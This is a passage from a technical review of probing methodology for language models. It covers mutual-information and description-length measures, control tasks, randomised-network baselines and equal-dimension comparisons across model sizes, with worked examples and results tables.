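Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question behind control tasks. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. The best probe is the most accurate one, because it gives the tightest estimate. They also objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They argued that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that there is no reason to penalise it.

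"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces random labels with a comparison between the hidden state and a simpler version of itself, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain is *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)), where *T* is the label, *R* is the hidden state and *c* is the simplification. The paper estimates that multilingual BERT contained more information about parts of speech than fixed fastText vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, its estimated gain over fastText was at most 12 per cent of the label's entropy.

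Mutual information is a poor guide to the effect of width. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if every sentence produces distinct hidden states, those states together contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A wide model and a narrow one would then contain the same information about the label, even if a linear probe performed very differently on them. The dispute over model size is about how easily a linear probe can extract that information, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that ease of extraction still needed a rigorous definition.

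*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points to one candidate, predictive 𝒱-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when a network processes its input further. A layer of random features could therefore raise it for linear probes without adding any information about the text.

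Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. A probe's average loss on new data is

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the true probabilities *p*. The loss can be low because the hidden state is informative or because the probe has learned to use it well, and each has its own term. They also argued that selectivity measured in loss instead of accuracy has almost the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' gain.

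That argument requires the control labels to be independent of the hidden state. A word's random tag is independent of its grammar, but once the tags are fixed, a hidden state that identifies the word also determines its tag. The term that the proof treats as constant varied in the prompting experiment. The empirical support is also weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz called this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave similar correlations, but those correlations are weak too.

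### Description length

The description length of a set of labels avoids some of these problems by counting the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give two ways to calculate it. The online code is the scheme in which sender and receiver retrain a probe after each batch. With *K* classes and batches that end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, its length in bits is

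*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*_i(labels *t*_i + 1 to *t*_{i+1} | their hidden states)

The sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1, and *p*_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first *t*_i examples assigns. Suppose 1,000 two-class labels are split into batches that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first batch takes 100 bits. If the probe typically assigns the right label a probability of 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.95, the other batches take 32, 30 and 44 bits, for a total of about 207. If the probabilities are instead 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, the total is about 334 bits.

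The variational code counts the cost of describing the probe's weights directly:

*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*_j | *h*_j)]

α is the distribution of weights that both sides assume beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term grows as the probe needs more precise or unusual weights.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The table gives the online code length in thousands of bits.

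| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The comparison by description length also depended less on the choice of probe. Description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe settings, while accuracy was higher for them in only two.

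Description length is a better test than final accuracy when a wide model merely lets a probe memorise more, because memorised labels need many examples or many weights, and both lengthen the code. But description length alone can't distinguish abstraction from the effect of more dimensions. If a wider model supplies random features that happen to predict the label well, the code gets shorter without any general representation of the concept. The control labels also took more than twice as many bits on the second recurrent layer as on the word vectors, so their code length also depends on how clearly each layer encodes word identity.

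### Controls for position

Giving each word a random label works as a control when the probe predicts a property of words. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply this control to whole sentences, which rarely recur. Most probes on current models classify prompts, answers or steps of reasoning, so their designers have to work out which shortcut a probe might take and build a control that rewards only that shortcut.

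Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions step by step, then copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions from 25 tasks.

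States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by inferring the position of a state and predicting the usual outcome there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes for each task:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label. A probe can solve it only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which question succeeds there becomes random.

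| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B, mean AUROC | Qwen 2.5 7B, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Success rates by position explain little of the real probes' performance. The real probes beat the within-position control on every task in both models, though only by 0.04 for Qwen on causal judgement questions. The control probes used penalties chosen for the real labels, so tuning them separately might have raised their scores somewhat.

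In a comparison across model sizes, the origin control serves the same purpose as random word labels in tagging. Its labels are arbitrary but carry over to new questions, so its accuracy can reflect a larger model's greater capacity to encode position. The within-position control has a lower ceiling, because even a probe that identifies every position exactly can only predict the success rate of states at that position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a bracket-matching task, control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, almost exactly the 0.2423 that position alone would give.

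### Controls for task format

A probe can easily pass a shuffled-label control and still detect the wrong concept. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* takes its deductive, inductive and abductive questions from three different benchmarks, one for each type, with 250 questions each. Its probe on Qwen3-14B was perfectly accurate, which would have given a selectivity of about 67 points against a shuffled-label control. But a probe for the source benchmark was also 100 per cent accurate, and the two sets of labels group the questions identically.

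To remove the effect of format, the researchers used a regression to predict each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, and they attribute all of the original accuracy to format.

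The drop can't support that conclusion, because accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model encoded reasoning type perfectly. Each type came from only one benchmark, and knowing the source is enough to predict each benchmark's average hidden state. Subtracting that prediction leaves all three groups with nearly the same average, so a logistic regression can barely separate them. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that the procedure may remove genuine signal and proposes removing only option count and response length, which the researchers did not try. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when they restricted the data to the two benchmarks with four options, so option count doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

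The experiment shows that 100 per cent probe accuracy is not evidence that the model encodes reasoning type when the dataset's formats predict its reasoning types. A better design would present every reasoning type in every format, so that neither label predicts the other. Removing the average effect of format would then leave any separate effect of reasoning type intact.

Researchers who can't rewrite the dataset can still measure how well the text alone predicts the label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a lexical control that replaces the hidden states with counts of three- to five-character strings, weighted by how distinctive they are. The control's accuracy is the same for every model probed, because the text doesn't change. If a small model's probe scores below the control and a large model's probe only matches it, the large model may just be making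 the wording easier for the probe to read.

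## Untrained and randomised networks as baselines

Counts of character strings show what a probe could learn from the wording, but not how much a network's width helps the probe learn it. Researchers measure this by probing a randomised network, which has the trained model's architecture and width but untrained, reinitialised or shuffled weights. If accuracy rises with size as fast on randomised networks as on trained ones, the trend doesn't require the network to have learned anything, and extra dimensions could explain it.

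### What survives random weights

An untrained transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector, so "river" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Each layer then adds a random function of that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The hidden state for "river" is therefore its original vector plus randomly transformed information about the preceding tokens.

The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in *n* dimensions is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.044 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 5,120. A linear probe can therefore pick out one token's vector with little interference from the others, and less in a wider network, so it can learn a separate answer for each word. The scrambled context also provides random features, which help when the label depends on a combination of words.

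*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) shows how well this can work. It tested sentence encoders on ten properties, with 100,000 training sentences for each. Its untrained encoders used pretrained word vectors, so only the layers on top were random, as in Wieting and Kiela's random projections. The table gives logistic regression results for one recurrent encoder, before and after training.

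| Task (accuracy, %) | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Whether the subject is plural | 81.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 63.1 | 68.8 | 80.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Whether a random word has replaced the original | 50.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 |
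| Which of 1,000 words a sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

The untrained encoder detects swapped words because its random recurrent layers transform each word differently depending on its position. Position shouldn't help with replaced words, though, and Conneau and colleagues could only suggest that other features of the architecture were responsible. An untrained convolutional encoder did much worse, scoring 47.5 per cent on sentence structure. A baseline therefore has to match the trained model's architecture as well as its width.

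Zhang and Bowman varied the number of labels in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). They compared trained and untrained recurrent networks, all with 1,000 coordinates, using small neural networks as probes. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy from the first recurrent layer.

| Share of labelled sentences used | Guessing each word's most common tag (%) | Untrained network (%) | Trained language model (%) |
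|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the labels, the probe on the trained network scored only 3 points higher than the probe on the untrained one. With 1 per cent of the labels, the gap was 20 points, and the probe on the untrained network did worse than a lookup table. On a harder task with 1,327 tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours, the same cut in labels widened the gap from 8 points to 23.

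Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many labelled sentences memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify nearby words from a single hidden state. The untrained networks beat every trained one, so the trained networks were better at tagging even though they retained less information about the exact words. Probes therefore have to be trained on the same number of labelled sentences at every model size, because the gap between trained and untrained networks with 50,000 sentences is a poor guide to the gap with 500.

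### How much of the score needs training

An untrained network can reproduce anywhere from none to nearly all of a probe's score. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that follow a permutation for several steps. On an untrained model, probes for the intermediate steps stayed within 0.008 of chance, probably because no single token reveals the answer.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that generates molecules. The probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly worked, and the researchers concluded that their probes were insensitive to what the network had learned.

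Most results lie in between. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measures a signature of memorised text in Pythia 70M, and a randomly initialised copy reproduced about three fifths of the average effect (0.188 against 0.323). The two networks differed more in which layers showed the effect. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding features in raw coordinates scored 0.801 on Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on a random copy, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral 7B the scores were 0.844 and 0.679, so the random copy scored about half as far above chance as the trained model. The researchers attribute the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between token vectors that survive random projection.

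### Choosing what to randomise

A model's embeddings are the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. Some baselines randomise them and others leave them as trained, which changes what the comparison measures.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights reinitialised | Architecture, width and token identity | Everything the model learned |
| Inner layers reinitialised, embeddings kept | The above, plus what the model learned about each token by itself | Learned processing of context |
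| Weights shuffled within each matrix | Architecture, width and the set of values in each matrix | The learned arrangement of those values |
| One random vector per word | Width and token identity | Context and everything the model learned |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture, width and whatever the model has learned so far | Later learning |
| One random Gaussian vector per example | Width and number of examples | Any connection with the text |

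Reinitialising all the weights gives the clearest baseline for comparing models of different sizes. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the inner layers, which isolates what those layers contribute. But a larger model's embeddings may contain more knowledge, so accuracy on this baseline could rise with size because of learning.

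The Gaussian baseline has the opposite problem. Its vectors are independent of the text, so held-out accuracy stays at chance at any width. Like shuffled labels, it can reveal a mistake in the set-up, but it can't show whether extra width helps a probe extract information from representations of real text.

The scale of the random weights can also affect probe accuracy. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* uses a default standard deviation of 0.02. An *n* × *n* random matrix with that standard deviation multiplies a vector's length by about 0.02√*n*, which is 0.45 at width 512 and 1.43 at width 5,120. A wider untrained network may therefore mix context more strongly, which could change its probe accuracy independently of the extra coordinates. Shuffling the trained weights, as Marks did with Llama-2-13B, avoids an arbitrary choice of scale. So does drawing new weights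 with the mean and variance of the trained ones, an option in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021).

Another baseline randomises the probe's direction rather than the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts to build a probe to distinguish test prompts from real conversations. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of six trained models. When they replaced the probe's direction with random ones, the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

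The average had to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. But the scores also varied little around that average, which suggests that the probe's direction was unusual among directions in the trained model. An untrained model might still have a direction that works just as well, because test prompts and real conversations differ in wording. Heidari and colleagues would have needed to fit their probe to an untrained model to find out.

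### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Regions of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from a randomly initialised BERT. Some components of its hidden states correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

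Correcting for multiple comparisons removes this false positive. It doesn't help when a probe is far better than chance but no better than it would be on a random network. For those cases the paper proposes a hypothesis test:

1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score, *T*.
2. Randomise the network *B* times. Each time, fit a new probe in the same way and record its score, *T*_b.
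3. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of *T*_b that are at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If 4 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, *p* = (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or just under 0.05. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one more draw, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks, *B*. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

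The test can also correct for the advantage deeper models have when researchers report only the best layer. If step 2 also picks the best layer of each random network, a 36-layer random network has as many chances to score well by luck as the trained model. Testing each layer separately requires more random networks. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 random networks.

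*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

**Sentiment.** Linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences from the average hidden state at each layer of BERT-base. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but at no layer was their performance statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the reinitialised models. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers. A larger sample might have revealed a difference, because each probe trained on only 900 sentences and the hidden states have 768 coordinates. A linear probe can fit almost any labelling of that many sentences if their hidden states are in general position.

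On 500 sentences, part-of-speech accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random models. The other layers may still carry part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The paper therefore focuses on the trained model's gain over the random ones.

The researchers also used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the inner layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates (an *R*² of about 0.45). *R*² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last few layers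 the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random models' scores.

A difference of 25 standard deviations is unmistakable but may still be small. If the random models' *R*² had a standard deviation of 0.002, the difference would be only 0.05. Most of what the probe could read about location was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings were trained, the result separates the layers' contribution from theirs but not the effect of learning from that of width.

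### Good probes before the first training step

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, including step 0, before any learning. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these checkpoints to compare when a task's answer becomes decodable from the final hidden state with when the model starts giving that answer. The table shows probe accuracy for Pythia 6.9B.

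| What the probe predicts | Step 0 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Whether a comparison of two numbers is true | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Whether the subject is plural ("The keys to the cabinet") | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An untrained network hasn't learned that 84 is greater than 64. But the 1,000 pairs used only 98 numbers, so each number appeared in about 20 pairs. The cross-validation kept both orders of a pair together but let individual numbers appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number from the training pairs and use those values on new pairs. He and colleagues conclude that these probes don't show that the model encodes the comparison, even at the end of training. The trained model's output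 favoured the larger number only 63 per cent of the time.

The result for recipients shows that random layers preserve some information about word order as well as word identity. Every pair of names appeared in two prompts that contained the same tokens, and only the order of the tokens showed who received the object. A probe that relied only on which words were present would have scored 50 per cent.

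The low starting score for plural subjects probably reflects a stricter split. All prompts with the same subject noun were in the same fold, so the probe was tested on nouns it had not been trained on. In an untrained network, the vector for "keys" is random and gives no information about the vector for "books". By step 512, about 0.4 per cent of the way through training, the probe's accuracy had risen to 0.93, which is good evidence of learning, even though the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Holding out the words that determine the label keeps the untrained baseline low, which makes the effect of training easier to see.

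He and colleagues also replaced the hidden states with Gaussian vectors of the same width. On the plural task, probes on these vectors stayed near chance, as expected on held-out examples. The step-0 probes are a more demanding baseline because the untrained model's 4,096 coordinates depend on the text. A researcher who used only the Gaussian control for the number tasks would have attributed all of the probe's accuracy above 50 per cent to training, although most of it was already present at step 0.

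### A baseline at every size

Researchers need a randomised baseline at every model size to find out whether width explains a trend. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues varied the width of their sentence vectors. Probe accuracy rose with width for an encoder trained to recognise entailment but not for one trained to translate. Without untrained encoders at each width for comparison, it is unclear whether the rise came from learning or from the extra coordinates.

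Suppose a researcher probes three trained models of increasing size for a concept, and accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent. The table shows two invented sets of results for untrained networks of the same sizes, with each result averaged over 20 random initialisations.

| Width | Trained (%) | Untrained, case A (%) | Gap in case A | Untrained, case B (%) | Gap in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
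| 512 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 68 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 86 | 74 | 12 | 69 | 17 |
| 4,096 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 70 | 20 |

In case A, the untrained networks improve by the same 10 points as the trained ones, so the trend is not evidence that larger models learned a better representation. In case B, the untrained networks improve by only 2 points, so the other 8 points depend on training.

*P*-values can't show whether the gap between trained and random networks grows with model size. If the trained model beats all 20 random ones at every size, *p* is 0.048 each time, however large the gap. The comparison needs the size of the gap and its uncertainty. If accuracy varies between initialisations with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average over 20 has a standard error of about 0.3, so a change of 8 points would be clear. A single initialisation at each size would be much less reliable.

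Like selectivity, the gap between trained and untrained networks is hard to interpret when accuracy is near its maximum. In case A, error reduction relative to the untrained network rises from 38 to 55 per cent while the gap in points stays constant. The results of He and colleagues are more extreme. For plural subjects followed by a clause, such as "The authors that admire the senators", step-0 accuracy was 0.56 in Pythia 1B and 0.73 in Pythia 6.9B. Probes on both trained models scored 1.00, so the gap shrank from 0.44 to 0.27 only because the baseline rose. The baseline also rose on the simpler plural task, from 0.45 to 0.60, but it fell from 0.53 to 0.43 when a phrase separated subject and verb. With one initialisation per size, these differences don't establish a trend.

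Subtracting the baseline also assumes that a trained model keeps the random features and adds learned ones. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest otherwise, since their trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words than the untrained ones. In case A, the larger trained models might have replaced random features with a better code for the concept and ended up with the same scores. A constant gap therefore shows only that width could explain the trend.

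### Equal width, different dimension

An untrained network has the same width as its trained counterpart, but its hidden states may vary along more or fewer directions. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, two directions held almost all the variance of a heavily penalised trained network, so its participation ratio was about 2. An untrained network of the same width spread its variance over hundreds of directions. The top two held 14 and 12 per cent, which puts its participation ratio between about 8 and 30. The probe therefore had more dimensions to work with in the untrained network than in the trained one.

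*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports more concentrated hidden states in random transformers than in trained ones, which suggests that untrained language models may use fewer dimensions. If so, an untrained baseline could understate how much extra dimensions help a probe on the trained model.

This affects how case B should be interpreted. Suppose the trained models' linear dimension grows by 3,000 between the smallest and the largest, while the untrained networks' grows by only 300. The flat baseline would show that width alone doesn't produce the trend. But training might have raised probe accuracy by spreading the hidden states over thousands of new directions, without giving the concept a more consistent code. Researchers can check this by reporting the linear dimension and participation ratio of both networks at each size, measured on the same text as the probe.

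## Comparing model sizes at equal dimension

Researchers can give the probe the same number of dimensions from every model. If the probe is still more accurate on the larger model, the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych called for equal-size comparisons of sentence encoders in 2019. Researchers can equalize the dimensions in several ways, each of which removes a different advantage of the larger model.

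| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Top *k* principal components | Extra probe weights and all low-variance directions | High-variance directions, each of which may combine every coordinate |
| Random projection to *k* dimensions | Extra probe weights | Most of the distances between hidden states |
| Random subset of *k* coordinates | Extra coordinates and the separate evidence in them | Information that the model repeats across coordinates |
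| Sparse probe on the best *k* coordinates | Extra probe weights | A larger pool to choose from |
| Random features added to the small model | The advantage of having more weights and more random features | Whatever else the larger model learned |
| Models of equal width and different depth | All extra width | Differences in depth, parameter count and training |

### Curves that meet and curves that stay apart

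Suppose one model has 1,024 coordinates and another has 4,096. A probe trained on unlimited labels for some concept is right 84 per cent of the time on the narrow model and 98 per cent on the wide one. A researcher picks *k* coordinates at random from each model, trains a new probe on each set, and repeats this for several values of *k*. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| *k* | Case A, narrow (%) | Case A, wide (%) | Case B, narrow (%) | Case B, wide (%) |
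|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55 | 55 | 68 | 82 |
| 64 | 60 | 60 | 77 | 92 |
| 256 | 69 | 69 | 82 | 96 |
| 1,024 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 97 |
| 4,096 | – | 98 | – | 98 |

In case A, every coordinate of both models adds the same small amount of independent evidence. The class averages differ by a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation on each coordinate, so accuracy with *k* coordinates is Φ(√*k* / 32) in either model. The wide model is more accurate only because it has 3,072 more coordinates. A safety monitor could benefit from the evidence in them, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the wide model codes the concept more consistently.

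In case B, each model repeats one noisy signal in all its coordinates and adds separate noise to each. The separate noise has 64 times the variance of the signal's own noise, which all the coordinates share. Combining *k* coordinates averages out the separate noise but not the shared noise, so accuracy is Φ(*c* / √(1 + 64/*k*)), where *c* is 1.03 for the narrow model and 2.02 for the wide one. The wide model leads by at least 13 points at every *k*, so its lead comes from a signal that is about twice as clear, not from the number of coordinates. A more consistent code could explain the clearer signal, but so could better knowledge of the facts or several codes that each work in one context.

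The researcher needs the whole sweep to tell these cases apart from a failed reduction. At *k* = 16 in case A, both probes score 55 per cent, but they might score the same if the reduction had removed most of the information about the concept.

### Principal components and weak directions

Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not include the one that encodes the concept. Suppose the concept separates two groups of sentences by 0.1 units along one direction, with noise of 0.02, in both models. A probe using this direction is right 99 per cent of the time. If 200 directions have more variance than this one in the narrow model and 800 do in the wide model, then at *k* = 256 the probe scores 99 per cent on the narrow model and 50 per cent on the wide one. At *k* = 1,024 it scores 99 per cent on both. A researcher who tried only 256 components would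 wrongly conclude that the narrow model represents the concept better.

Marks's XOR directions were weak in this way, and *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) describes another such direction. In the smallest GPT-2, a probe that predicts the model's errors relies on a low-variance direction whose cosine with the first principal component is only 0.002. This small cosine shows that the first component contains almost none of the signal. It doesn't by itself show that the direction has low variance, because a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with that component.

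The same problem complicates *Scale matters*, a study of brain recordings. The study used the hidden states of models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters to predict the activity recorded by electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to a 30-minute story. With ridge regression, predictions improved with the logarithm of model size and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

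To control for width, they reduced every model's states to the same number of principal components and fitted an ordinary least-squares regression. The logarithmic trend remained, though predictions were much less accurate overall. They concluded that dimensionality alone doesn't explain the larger models' better match to the brain.

A reviewer noticed that the reduction seemed to hurt larger models more. The researchers replied that principal components may leave out low-variance features that ridge regression can use. If those features belong to a better representation of language, the reduction handicapped the larger models, and the surviving trend is more impressive. But the features could be thousands of weak, unrelated cues, in which case extra dimensions explain part of the larger models' original lead. The researchers also changed the regression method when they reduced the number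 of dimensions, so either change could have caused the drop. Fitting ridge regression to the components would separate the effects of the two changes.

### E5-Mistral at a quarter of its width

In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) reduced a single wide model to the width of a narrower one. The task was to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, with five labelled examples of each. The text encoders were MiniLM, BGE-large and E5-Mistral, which is a large language model adapted to produce text vectors.

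| Classifier (accuracy, %) | MiniLM, 384 | BGE-large, 1,024 | E5-Mistral, 4,096 | E5-Mistral reduced to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 79.7 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Nearest class average | 76.8 | 84.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Linear discriminant with shrinkage | 77.1 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 75.4 |

The widest encoder had the least accurate probe, and reducing its dimension by three quarters with principal component analysis made almost no difference. The last classifier in the table, which corrects for how examples spread within each class, helped E5-Mistral far more than BGE-large, both before and after the reduction. Qu concluded that these patterns depend on the encoder, not its dimension.

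The test provides only limited evidence about dimension. The weights of a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights are always a weighted sum of its training vectors, so its predictions depend on the texts only through the dot products between their vectors. If the discarded components held little variance, those products barely changed, and the probe's predictions could barely change either. The result shows that the number of coordinates isn't the problem, but the reduced vectors may still vary along nearly as many important directions as before. With only 385 labelled examples, a sweep would be informative only below *k* = 385.

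The number of labeled examples mattered much more. The probe on BGE-large was 21.7 points more accurate than the one on E5-Mistral with two examples per category, and 4.0 points more accurate with 30. However, comparing three unrelated encoders can't show what happens when one family grows, and Qu found no encoder of BGE-large's type with more than 1,024 coordinates.

### Maps and calendars in Llama-2

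Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, combined a component sweep with a comparison of model sizes within one family. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works through three Llama-2 models, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each headline or name. They then used ridge regression on these states to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date of each person's death, work's release or headline's publication. The hidden states have 4,096 coordinates in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

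They also trained probes on data that left out a whole block, such as a country or a decade, and tested them on that block. For each name, the error in the table is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to that name's correct answer than its own prediction does. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | *R*², 7B | *R*², 70B | Error on missing blocks, 7B | Error on missing blocks, 70B |
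|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Location in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| Location in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| Date of a headline | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

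*R*² rises with model size on every task. Because thousands of weights could let a probe memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on the top *k* principal components, using 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As *k* grew, the probes learned to put places and dates in the right order much sooner than they learned to predict exact values. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models represent space and time explicitly, with enough variance to appear in the top dozen components. On their reading, the probe needs more weights to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. The first few components mostly separated types of name, such as cities from landmarks, which is one reason a very small *k* doesn't work well.

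A concept can also need several components because it follows a curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to fit a curved path for release dates in the 7-billion-parameter model. A probe restricted to one direction would lose some of the date information.

The sweep makes wholesale memorisation an unlikely explanation for the probes' success. Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted it that way, but they didn't treat it as a test of why larger models do better. The results on missing blocks are more useful for that question. For headlines and creative works, the error on missing years and decades falls clearly with size, so the larger model's advantage isn't limited to the periods in the training set. For places in the world, the error on missing countries hardly changes with size, and even when the training set included the country, the error was 0.071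 in both models. The rise in *R*² from 0.881 to 0.911 is therefore weak evidence that the larger model has a better map of the world.

### Random projections and random subsets

A random projection multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix with *k* rows. If the entries are independent normal draws with variance 1/*k*, the squared distance between two states stays the same on average. Its typical error is √(2/*k*), which is 18 per cent at *k* = 64 and 4 per cent at *k* = 1,024. This error doesn't depend on the original width, so the projection preserves distances equally well for wide and narrow models.

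The effect on a probe depends on how many directions the states use. The few-shot formula measures this by the participation ratio *D*, and a random projection changes *D* to about

*D* / (1 + *D* / *k*)

If *D* is 35, projecting to 1,024 dimensions lowers it only to 34 and leaves the larger model's geometry nearly intact. If the variance is spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, *D* falls to 819, and with unlimited labels the probe's accuracy would drop from 98 to 84 per cent, as in case A. A lead that survives random projection therefore doesn't come from the number of probe weights. It could still come from distances that the model's extra width helped to create, for example by giving it room to compute more nonlinear combinations of features.

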